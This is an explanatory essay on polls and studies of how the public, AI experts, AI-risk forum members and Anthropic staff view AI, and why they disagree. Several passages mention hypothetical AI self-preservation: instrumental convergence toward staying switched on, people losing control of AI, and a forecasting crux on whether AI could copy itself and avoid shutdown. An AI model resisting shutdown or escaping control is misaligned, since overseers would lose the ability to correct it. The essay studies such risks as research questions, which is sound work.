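Knowledge and attitude can be linked across a whole sample even when some groups within it don't fit the pattern. Wang, Boerman and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence divide*, looked for such groups in a survey of 1,088 people in the Netherlands. They asked four factual questions about how AI selects news and entertainment online, had people rate their own skill at recognising and controlling this selection, and asked whether people liked it. They then used a statistical method to sort the 1,059 people with complete answers into five groups, with similar results within each group.

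| Group | Share | Right answers out of 4 | Self-rated skill (1–5) | Attitude to AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 43.9% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Expert advocates | 24.7% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Expert skeptics | 15.2% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Unskilled skeptics | 9.3% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neutral unskilled | 6.8% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The label "expert" overstates how much the knowledgeable sceptics knew, since they did not differ significantly from average users in either knowledge or skill. The two sceptical groups had the lowest possible opinion of AI, but 161 of their 260 members knew about as much as an average user, so assuming that a given sceptic was ignorant would have been wrong more often than not.

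The most knowledgeable group was also the most positive, which gives some support to the view that knowledge leads to approval. But Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,425 other people and found both groups of sceptics and the neutral unskilled again, but not the expert advocates. The survey also dates from June 2021, before ChatGPT, and covered only AI that personalises news and entertainment. People who disliked that use of AI might still have approved of others, such as detecting tumours.

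### How experts and the public differ

Four questions about news recommendations are a very limited test of expertise. Two surveys have compared the public with people who work on AI. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI researchers and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars or destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of them on six-point scales, which the team converted to a range of −100 to 100.

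| Average judgement | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| How risky it is | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| How useful it is | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| How good or bad it would be overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

One step on the original scale equals 40 points, so the gaps are about a third to a half of a step. Even the experts rated these developments slightly negatively on average, probably because the list included many unpleasant ones. The two groups largely agreed on which developments were better or worse (a correlation of 0.855).

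On some statements, experts and the public were much further apart. Experts rated self-driving cars at 50.0 overall, while the public rated them at 3.6. The public thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI (18.1), while experts thought it unlikely (−24.2). But experts were much more negative than the public about AI dividing society (−78.1 against −40.1), and also more negative about AI knowing everything about them (−62.8 against −47.0). Only about 25 experts judged each statement, so these individual figures are rough.

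Pew Research Center found much larger gaps between experts and the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through the programmes of AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. While 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, only 39% of experts did. The two groups had similar views on regulation, and more than half of each worried that the government would not go far enough.

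### Why experts are more hopeful

Experts may be more hopeful about AI because they know more. This fits Tully and colleagues' finding that people with higher test scores feared AI less and thought it was more capable. But Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier. Knowledge doesn't explain all of Brauner and colleagues' results either. Experts were slightly more likely than the public to expect AI to destroy many jobs (56.5 against 45.7), but rated this outcome about neutral, while the public rated it clearly bad (2.9 against −33.5). Experts may know of benefits that would make up for the losses, or they may be less worried about other people's jobs.

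Self-interest probably matters too. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Both groups know a lot about AI, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap. Company employees may want to think well of their employers, or they may have seen careful work that outsiders haven't. Researchers who distrust AI companies are also less likely to take jobs at them. University researchers have an interest in AI's success too, since many depend on it for grants and students.

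People who dislike AI also rarely choose a career in it. Suppose that 17% of a population is hopeful about AI, as in Pew's survey of the public. If six in every thousand hopeful people become AI researchers, and one in every thousand of the rest do, then a population of 100,000 produces 102 hopeful researchers and 83 others. About 55% of researchers would be hopeful, almost exactly Pew's figure for experts, even if none of them had changed their minds by learning about AI. Most experts chose the field years ago, when the public thought differently, so the example shows only that selection could be large enough to matter.

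Experts also differ from the public in age and sex. In the German study, 93 of the 119 experts were men, and the experts' median age was about 37, compared with 51 for the public. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36% of women did. If half of the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive effect would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

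Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, because both questioned people only once and neither tested their knowledge of AI. A better study would question students before they choose a subject and again several years later, comparing those who studied AI with those who started with similar opinions but studied something else. Until someone does this, experts' optimism is weaker evidence about AI than their knowledge of how it works. It also hides serious disagreements among experts.

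### When knowledge widens a disagreement

Even if the public knew everything experts know, people might still disagree. In a 2012 study, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on their knowledge of science and skill with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried. If ignorance explained people's lack of concern, those with higher scores should have been more worried.

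That average combined two opposite trends. Among people who favoured equality and collective action, those with higher scores were slightly more worried about the climate, while among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, higher scorers were less worried. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the people who were best at science and mathematics.

Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about climate change can do that person a lot of harm. People therefore have a reason to defend their group's view, and those who are good with numbers are better at defending it. James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out in 2019 that people who are trying to find the truth could produce the same results if they trusted different sources. Both explanations seem plausible, and the survey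 can't distinguish them.

Something similar could happen in forums about AI. A numerate critic could point out that Google's figure for the water used by a chatbot reply leaves out power plants, and a numerate enthusiast could show that *The Washington Post*'s figure was much too high. Both would be right, but each might become surer of their own side after checking only the figure they wanted to be wrong.

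So far, this split is more a risk for AI than a description of current opinion. Fernbach's team did not find it over GM food, which was not a partisan issue in the United States. Opinion on AI has not settled along party lines either, since Democrats and Republicans quickly swapped places in their confidence in it. If one party firmly commits to opposing AI, better education about the technology could widen the disagreement.

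### Familiarity and dislike in 2026

In August 2026, the technology magazine Futurism published *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026), which relied mainly on a poll by Bentley University and Gallup. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

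Other polls found a similar pattern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that more Americans were using AI while views of it were getting worse. Pew Research Center reported in June that chatbot use was up and opinion leaned negative.

The share of people who feel knowledgeable about AI and the share who oppose it can rise together without one causing the other. If six people out of 100 came to feel knowledgeable about AI over two years and eight others turned against it, a pollster would see about the same changes as Gallup did, although nobody who learned about AI had come to dislike it. To support his conclusion, Wilkins would need to show that the same people changed in both ways.

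The Gallup poll also measured how much people thought they knew, which can be far from what they actually know, as it was for Fernbach's GM food opponents and Rutgers' daily users. News about AI and layoffs could easily make people feel better informed and more worried without teaching them how AI works.

The choice of starting year matters too. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, so the 39% in 2026 was a return to an earlier level. Over those three years, the share among adults under 30 rose from 30% to 47%. Since the national figure hardly changed, people aged 30 and over must have become less negative on average. Yet Gallup found that familiarity had increased in every age group since 2024, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain why young adults became more negative.

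Surveys that compare individuals give little support to the headline. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* that Americans with more experience of AI considered its uses more acceptable. This may be because people who already like AI use it more, though most Reddit users who explained their trust or distrust cited their own experience. But using AI does not seem to make people much less worried about it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August 2026, compared with half of all Americans.

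### Opposition that benefits would not change

If ignorance does not explain much opposition to AI, moral conviction might. A moral conviction is a belief that something is right or wrong in itself, for everyone, rather than a matter of taste. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that researchers have linked such convictions to political activity, intolerance of opposing views and resistance to majority influence. People on a forum may therefore find it hard to talk someone out of a moral conviction about AI, even if a forum helped create it.

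Before working with Fernbach, the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans about GM food. They reported in 2016 that 64% of respondents opposed it, and that 71% of those opponents wanted it banned whatever the risks and benefits. Moral conviction and poor knowledge of science can therefore both be common among opponents of the same technology.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, applied the idea to AI. The researchers first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), headlines moralised AI slightly more than GM food or vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Journalists write headlines to attract readers, so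 this is better evidence about the news than about public opinion.

The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed them, depending on the use. Most opponents said good results would not change their minds. Most also thought the use was as wrong in small amounts as in large ones, and that it would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the paper reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered, apparently all but chatbots.

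People who would never drop their objection to a particular use of AI are still a minority. If they are just over half of that use's opponents, they make up about 22% of the population for the most unpopular use and 3% for the least unpopular.

Some participants returned 75 or 573 days after the survey for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. They used AI 42% less for each standard deviation increase in how much they had moralised it in the survey. This is strong evidence that people meant what they had told the researchers. But a lasting dislike of AI for some other reason could explain both the survey answers and the behaviour, so the result doesn't prove that moral conviction caused them to avoid it.

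The researchers also found that people who opposed one use of AI tended to oppose the others. They think this reflects one general moral feeling about AI rather than separate judgements about each use. Eriksson and colleagues reached a rather different conclusion after asking 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each person judged 12 of these, ticking whether they were risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. These five qualities predicted very accurately which uses people would accept on average.

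Both results can be right, because people who dislike AI in general can still object to some uses more than others. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 7, one woman gives a scheduling assistant a 7 and an AI judge a 4, while another gives them a 4 and a 1. The second woman is more hostile to AI in general, which is the pattern Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe. But both women rate the AI judge three points lower, perhaps because it is riskier and nobody would be accountable for its mistakes, as Eriksson and colleagues would expect.

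### When refusing is reasonable

People who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. The summary quoted by Marginal Revolution concludes that when someone gives three reasons against AI and all of them fail, "You're watching someone feel." This goes further than the evidence. People often have both moral and practical objections, and may mention the practical ones because they expect a stranger to accept them more readily. They can also have strong feelings about a claim that is true.

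Refusing to weigh benefits can be reasonable too. Someone who won't buy a stolen bicycle should not change her mind when she learns how good it is. An illustrator who believes that companies trained image generators on stolen work could reject AI art for the same reason. The survey would classify her as insensitive to consequences, but she might change her mind if a company paid artists for a licence. Questions about benefits alone cannot distinguish her from someone whom no fact would persuade.

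Some participants may also not have accepted the question's premise. Someone who distrusts AI companies may find it hard to imagine that AI has proved safe, because he expects the companies would be the ones announcing it. If he says that proof of safety wouldn't change his mind, he may be expressing distrust of the evidence rather than a moral principle, and that distrust would be closer to what happens in an echo chamber.

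In a follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) agrees that a principled refusal of AI could be reasonable and then asks whether it actually is, according to the essay's introduction. Michael Inzlicht, her doctoral supervisor, has been less neutral. Introducing her earlier essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, he called AI "normal technology" and complained that smart people "lose their minds" when anyone praises it. His views don't make the data wrong, but they are relevant because the research focuses on the rigidity of people who disagree with him.

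Supporters of AI may be just as rigid. In one version of the working paper's abstract, the researchers say they compared how opponents and supporters justified their views, but they report unwillingness to change only among opponents. A matching question for supporters would be whether they would still approve of AI art if it put most illustrators out of work, or of more powerful AI if researchers showed that it was likely to escape human control. Some would probably say yes because they also hold moral convictions, such as that people have a right to use whatever tools they like or that holding back progress is wrong.

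## Agreement inside AI-risk forums and AI companies

People who discuss AI catastrophe on specialist forums or work at AI companies mostly know far more about AI than people who answer opinion polls. Their knowledge should help them notice bad arguments, but Kahan's study of climate opinion suggests that able people can also use their ability to defend what their group already thinks. Members of a well-informed group may also have learned much of what they know from one another.

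### LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning better. He also used it to argue that a machine much smarter than people would be disastrous unless people first worked out how to give it the right goals. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement's members began with causes such as distributing malaria nets, and many came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe mattered more. The two sites share many readers, and people often post the same essay on both.

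*AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes effective altruism and LessWrong's "rationalism" as the movements that popularised AI safety. Both movements also influenced AI companies. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though Yudkowsky had not wanted this. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

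Both forums sort posts by votes, as Reddit does, but long-standing members' votes can count for more. Readers can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. This makes it easier for a careful but unpopular comment to stay visible, though the extra weight of long-standing members' votes may make it harder.

### The charge of insularity

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people around these ideas as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. They looked for this in web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

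They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the AI-risk forums. She decides to work on AI risk and joins a company that builds language models. In her spare time, she reads safety research on the same forums. She keeps finding new people and papers, but many of them start from the same few arguments. If she treats the club, the careers advice and the research as separate reasons to worry, she is committing correlation neglect.

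Ahmed and colleagues also stress the role of funding. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for a large round of grants through the FTX Future Fund. They say these grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund closed when his company, FTX, went bankrupt that November. A funder with firm views can change a field without asking anyone to lie, because researchers who already share those views get more money and write more papers.

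The prizes are harder to interpret. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its estimate of the risk from AI, in either direction. FTX collapsed before the deadline. The offer suggests that the fund's staff were open to changing their minds, although they would also have been the main judges of whether an argument had succeeded.

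Ahmed and colleagues explain persuasively how the community works, but they did not set out to show that it is unusually insular. They chose not to examine other groups in depth, including AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on harms that AI already causes. A later analysis of co-authorship found that both fields are insular. About 83% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field, compared with the 50% expected if the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors at random.

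The paper itself appeared among like-minded work. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the paper's journal issue argued that a few industrialists' power, wealth and ideology limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. A shared outlook doesn't make Ahmed and colleagues wrong, nor does it make LessWrong's members wrong about AI.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the charge more mildly, saying that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's baggage "and, perhaps, some of its strengths". One strength is having to satisfy reviewers who don't share one's assumptions. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, it drew three comments. Two were about how hard the text was to read, and the third was an apology from the person who had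 posted it. Nobody discussed the charge, which reflects poorly on the forum, though the sample is tiny.

### Dissent and dated forecasts

Members of these forums can fairly reply that they criticise one another in public and reward such criticism. On 29 November 2026, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) published *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a 38-minute critique of the AI company with the closest ties to the community. CA23 called Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed", but first gave six arguments in its favour. The post had a score of 111 soon after it was published. Members of an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense, who distrust critics in advance, would be unlikely to reward a post like that.

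CA23 and Anthropic nevertheless agree that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. People on a forum can argue at length about how to handle a danger without ever testing whether it is real. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote that AI safety researchers had adopted an anthropomorphism that "approaches dogma", because they assumed that any sufficiently capable system would resemble an animal. He pointed out that AI systems, unlike animals, did not evolve under pressure to survive and reproduce. If he is right, some of the community's best-known predictions lose much of their support.

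Many members also give their predictions dates and probabilities, so others can check them. If someone makes a hundred forecasts at 30%, about thirty should come true, whereas nobody can ever show that "AI will become dangerous before long" is false. A group that keeps records of its forecasts will sometimes produce good evidence against itself, which Kennedy's advisers did not do and most subreddits don't do either.

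### Saying whom you defer to

Members of these forums also try to separate their own opinions from those they have picked up from others. They use "independent impression", or "inside view", for the view someone would hold based on their own reading of the evidence. An "all-things-considered" view also takes account of what other people think, and someone who trusts a better-informed forecaster should act on it. Problems arise when people share their all-things-considered view without saying what it is based on.

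Suppose a well-known forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030. Four forum members have looked into the question, and each would say 20%. They respect the forecaster, so each moves halfway towards the forecaster's figure.

| | Own impression | View after deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 60% | 60% |
| Each of the four members | 20% | 40% |
| Average of all five | 28% | 44% |

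A newcomer who asks all five for their view and takes the average gets 44%. Because the forecaster's opinion is also half of everyone else's answer, it makes up three-fifths of that result, not the one-fifth she thinks she gave it. The group also looks more united than it is. If the members forget that their 40% already includes the forecaster's opinion and move halfway again next year, they will reach 50% without learning anything new.

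If all five give their own impressions, the newcomer can see that four of them disagree with the forecaster. She might still decide that the forecaster knows best and lean towards 60%, but she would do so knowingly.

The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people without time to form their own view name the person they rely on, instead of just saying "median 2040". Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, and a median of 2040 means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it. The post's sample answers include "I don’t have independent views and I honestly don’t know who to defer to", which few people arguing about AI online admit.

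Some people follow the advice. On the forum page *Broad timelines*, a user gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The user adds that deferring to other experts would not push these dates back by much. Readers can therefore treat the figures as mostly the user's own judgement.

People may honestly describe an impression as independent even though others have influenced it. One forum user admitted that two prominent forecasters' predicted dates had shaped opinions that felt like the user's own. The Californians in Nolan's study underrated their neighbours' influence on them, so they too would probably have described their impressions as more independent than they were.

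### Whom forum users defer to

In October 2022, 91 users of the two forums answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Each could name a first, second and third choice. The organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well known on the forums, came next, and each was named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving first choices more weight than third choices hardly changed the results.

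Deference was therefore concentrated on five people, whose views were not fully independent. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Some of the people chosen less often may also have deferred to the five. Far fewer people deferred to surveys of AI researchers, which draw on thousands of people, though one commenter thought this sensible because AI researchers are not trained forecasters.

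But those who relied on the same few people could still disagree on a date. Around that time, Cotra's median was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected very advanced AI within about five to seven years. Someone who deferred to both would have had to think about why they differed.

The survey probably understates deference. Users of these forums admire people who work things out for themselves, so respondents may have exaggerated how much they had done so. The survey also didn't define how much reading someone must do before a view counts as independent. Anyone could take part, and the 91 volunteers are a small and probably unusual fraction of the forums' users.

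### What AI experts know about AI safety

People who worry about AI catastrophe often say that less worried researchers have never looked at the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking AI experts how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Only about ten respondents worked on AI safety, and most of them had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

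| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

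Field overstates the experts' ignorance in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In his results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. Many experts also knew little about specialised ideas from ordinary machine learning. For example, 41% knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a statistical tool.

Experts who knew AI safety ideas less well were less worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the better-informed group had only about 25 members, so the 15% represents about four people. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about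 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, and this could well be true of some experts. A researcher who has never thought about instrumental convergence may assume that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody had programmed it to fear death. Once she sees that a machine can pursue almost any goal more easily while it is switched on, she has a new reason to worry.

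The survey results would look much the same if people worried about AI before they learned the vocabulary. People who already fear AI go to the forums and pick up the terms there, while people who find the idea silly don't read them. Yudkowsky coined "coherent extrapolated volition", so knowing the phrase is partly a sign of having spent time in his circle. Similarly, people who can define transubstantiation are probably more likely than average to be Catholic, but few atheists would accept that as evidence for the doctrine.

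The few safety researchers alone could produce most of the correlation. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than the others, on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.19, even if knowing the idea made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

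Field also tested whether a short text could change the experts' views. He randomly assigned each expert to read one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of them clearly changed the experts' views. However, only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a few pages is also much less exposure than spending years on a forum.

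Most of the experts (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both, so the experts can't be divided simply into worried and unworried. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a catastrophe is unlikely and still think researchers should be concerned about it.

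### What Anthropic's staff expect

An AI company resembles the groups Janis described more than a forum does, and many of its employees own shares in it. Employees at Anthropic, whose founders feared AI from the start, also have a shared mission to protect.

Still, people connected with the company disagree sharply about danger. According to Nolan's article, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit over safety in September 2026 and spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of keeping safety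 at the centre. Resignations like Coxon's are clear evidence of dissent, but they also leave the remaining staff slightly more in agreement.

Anthropic's staff largely agree about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company, found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of these staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

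The two groups answered under slightly different conditions. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, explains that 1,334 employees took an internal poll in August, while a polling firm questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel that people sign up for. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out the 12–21% who did so on each question. Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When the firm repeated the survey in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

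Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so perhaps a quarter of them responded. If only half of those who didn't respond expected a Nobel-level discovery, the figure for the whole company would be about 61%, still far above the public's.

Anthropic's staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do, so the employees were not just exaggerating today's products. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But 59% of the staff said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues think this difference in experience explains much of the gap.

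That is plausible, but an engineer may not learn much about a dentist's work from writing software with the best available models. Selection and self-interest probably also play some part, as they may among the experts in Pew's survey. None of this shows whether the 91% are right.

### Scoring the forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

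For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd also checked his own predictions. In March 2025, he had written that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

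Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, so he belongs to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The result also supports his long-held view that people should take rapid progress seriously. But he published his figures in advance, and by his own account they were too low, whereas hype would tend to make them too high.

He is perhaps too kind to the company leaders. He writes that you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Taking three times as long as promised is a big miss for anyone who planned around it. Still, the leaders were closer than people who expected the same thing in ten years.

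The scores also cover only eighteen months. If AI improves quickly for any reason, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all turn out too low, so they are not separate tests of anyone's judgement. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look wise whenever progress happens to be fast. The scores are good evidence that company leaders were not just inventing their claims, but weaker evidence that they will be right about the next five years.

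### Being right in a closed group

A hospital's staff may all believe that its new wing will open a year late. They eat lunch together, repeat the same rumours and tease anyone who defends the builders. But they also walk past the site every morning, so they may be right. An outsider judging their forecast would want to know what they have seen, and how many would still agree if each had looked at the site alone.

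AI company employees use models before the public does and can see how quickly each one improves on the last. An outsider who dismissed their forecasts as groupthink in early 2025 would have been less accurate than one who believed them but added a year to the predicted dates. Selection and shared interests are reasons to give a group's agreement less weight, but they don't show that the group is wrong.

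A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting danger. Forecasts about mathematics tests can be checked within months, whereas nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction. Suppose one group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a reader thinks each group equally likely to be right. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, the first estimate implies about a 98% chance that the first two years pass safely, and the second implies nearly 100%. After two safe years, the reader's confidence in the first group should fall only from 50% to about 49.5%.

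The capability forecasts are relevant to one argument about danger, that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about. In Field's survey, 42% agreed with this, but it has become much harder to defend. People who expect such systems soon still have to show that the systems would pursue harmful goals and that safeguards would fail. Coxon and his former colleagues could have made identical forecasts about FrontierMath, so safety experiments and structured debates between experts are better ways to test what they disagree about.

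## Where informed critics and informed supporters disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 22 people who disagreed about AI catastrophe to spend eight weeks finding out why. The institute published its report on the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

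Eleven of the participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two specialists. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. The two groups therefore differed in background as well as opinion, and the concerned group came largely from the community that Ahmed and colleagues call insular.

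Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups were still about 20 percentage points apart at the end, and many participants said the arguments were not why their forecasts had changed.

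Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work. But the concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

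These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of reasoning, because an argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of holding. The concerned group answered that survival also requires many things to go right, and that by the same calculation it has a 33% chance if it depends on five safeguards that are each 80% likely to work. The calculation doesn't settle which list of steps is right.

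### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides expect different answers. For example, a worried forecaster who puts the risk at 20% might raise it to 24% if METR finds these abilities and lower it to 14% if it does not. She thinks a finding is 60% likely, so her estimates average out at 20% (0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 14). A sceptic thinks a finding is only 20% likely. If he is right, her estimate should fall to 16% on average (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 14). If they both thought a finding was 60% likely, the answer could still change her estimate a lot, but they would not expect it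 to bring them closer on average.

The participants' actual cruxes would narrow the gap by less than this. One of the strongest would reduce the 22.7-percentage-point gap by about 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that information alone will bring agreement, since the participants had weeks to talk, good material and opponents who understood them. But most had probably already heard the main arguments and taken them into account. People new to the subject might change their views more, as people at Meta's forum did on some questions about chatbots. The institute also chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so they are not typical even of experts.

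Both groups agreed that it would be highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds. Treating a respected colleague's change of mind as evidence can be sensible. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may keep its view after the evidence has changed.

### The 2026 panel

Forecasters have shifted more since then, though on a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents used a ten-point scale to rate how important AI would be by 2040. Credit cards score 7 on that scale, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the difference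 between the two groups. The ratings measure importance, not danger, so they do not show that the groups now agree about catastrophe.

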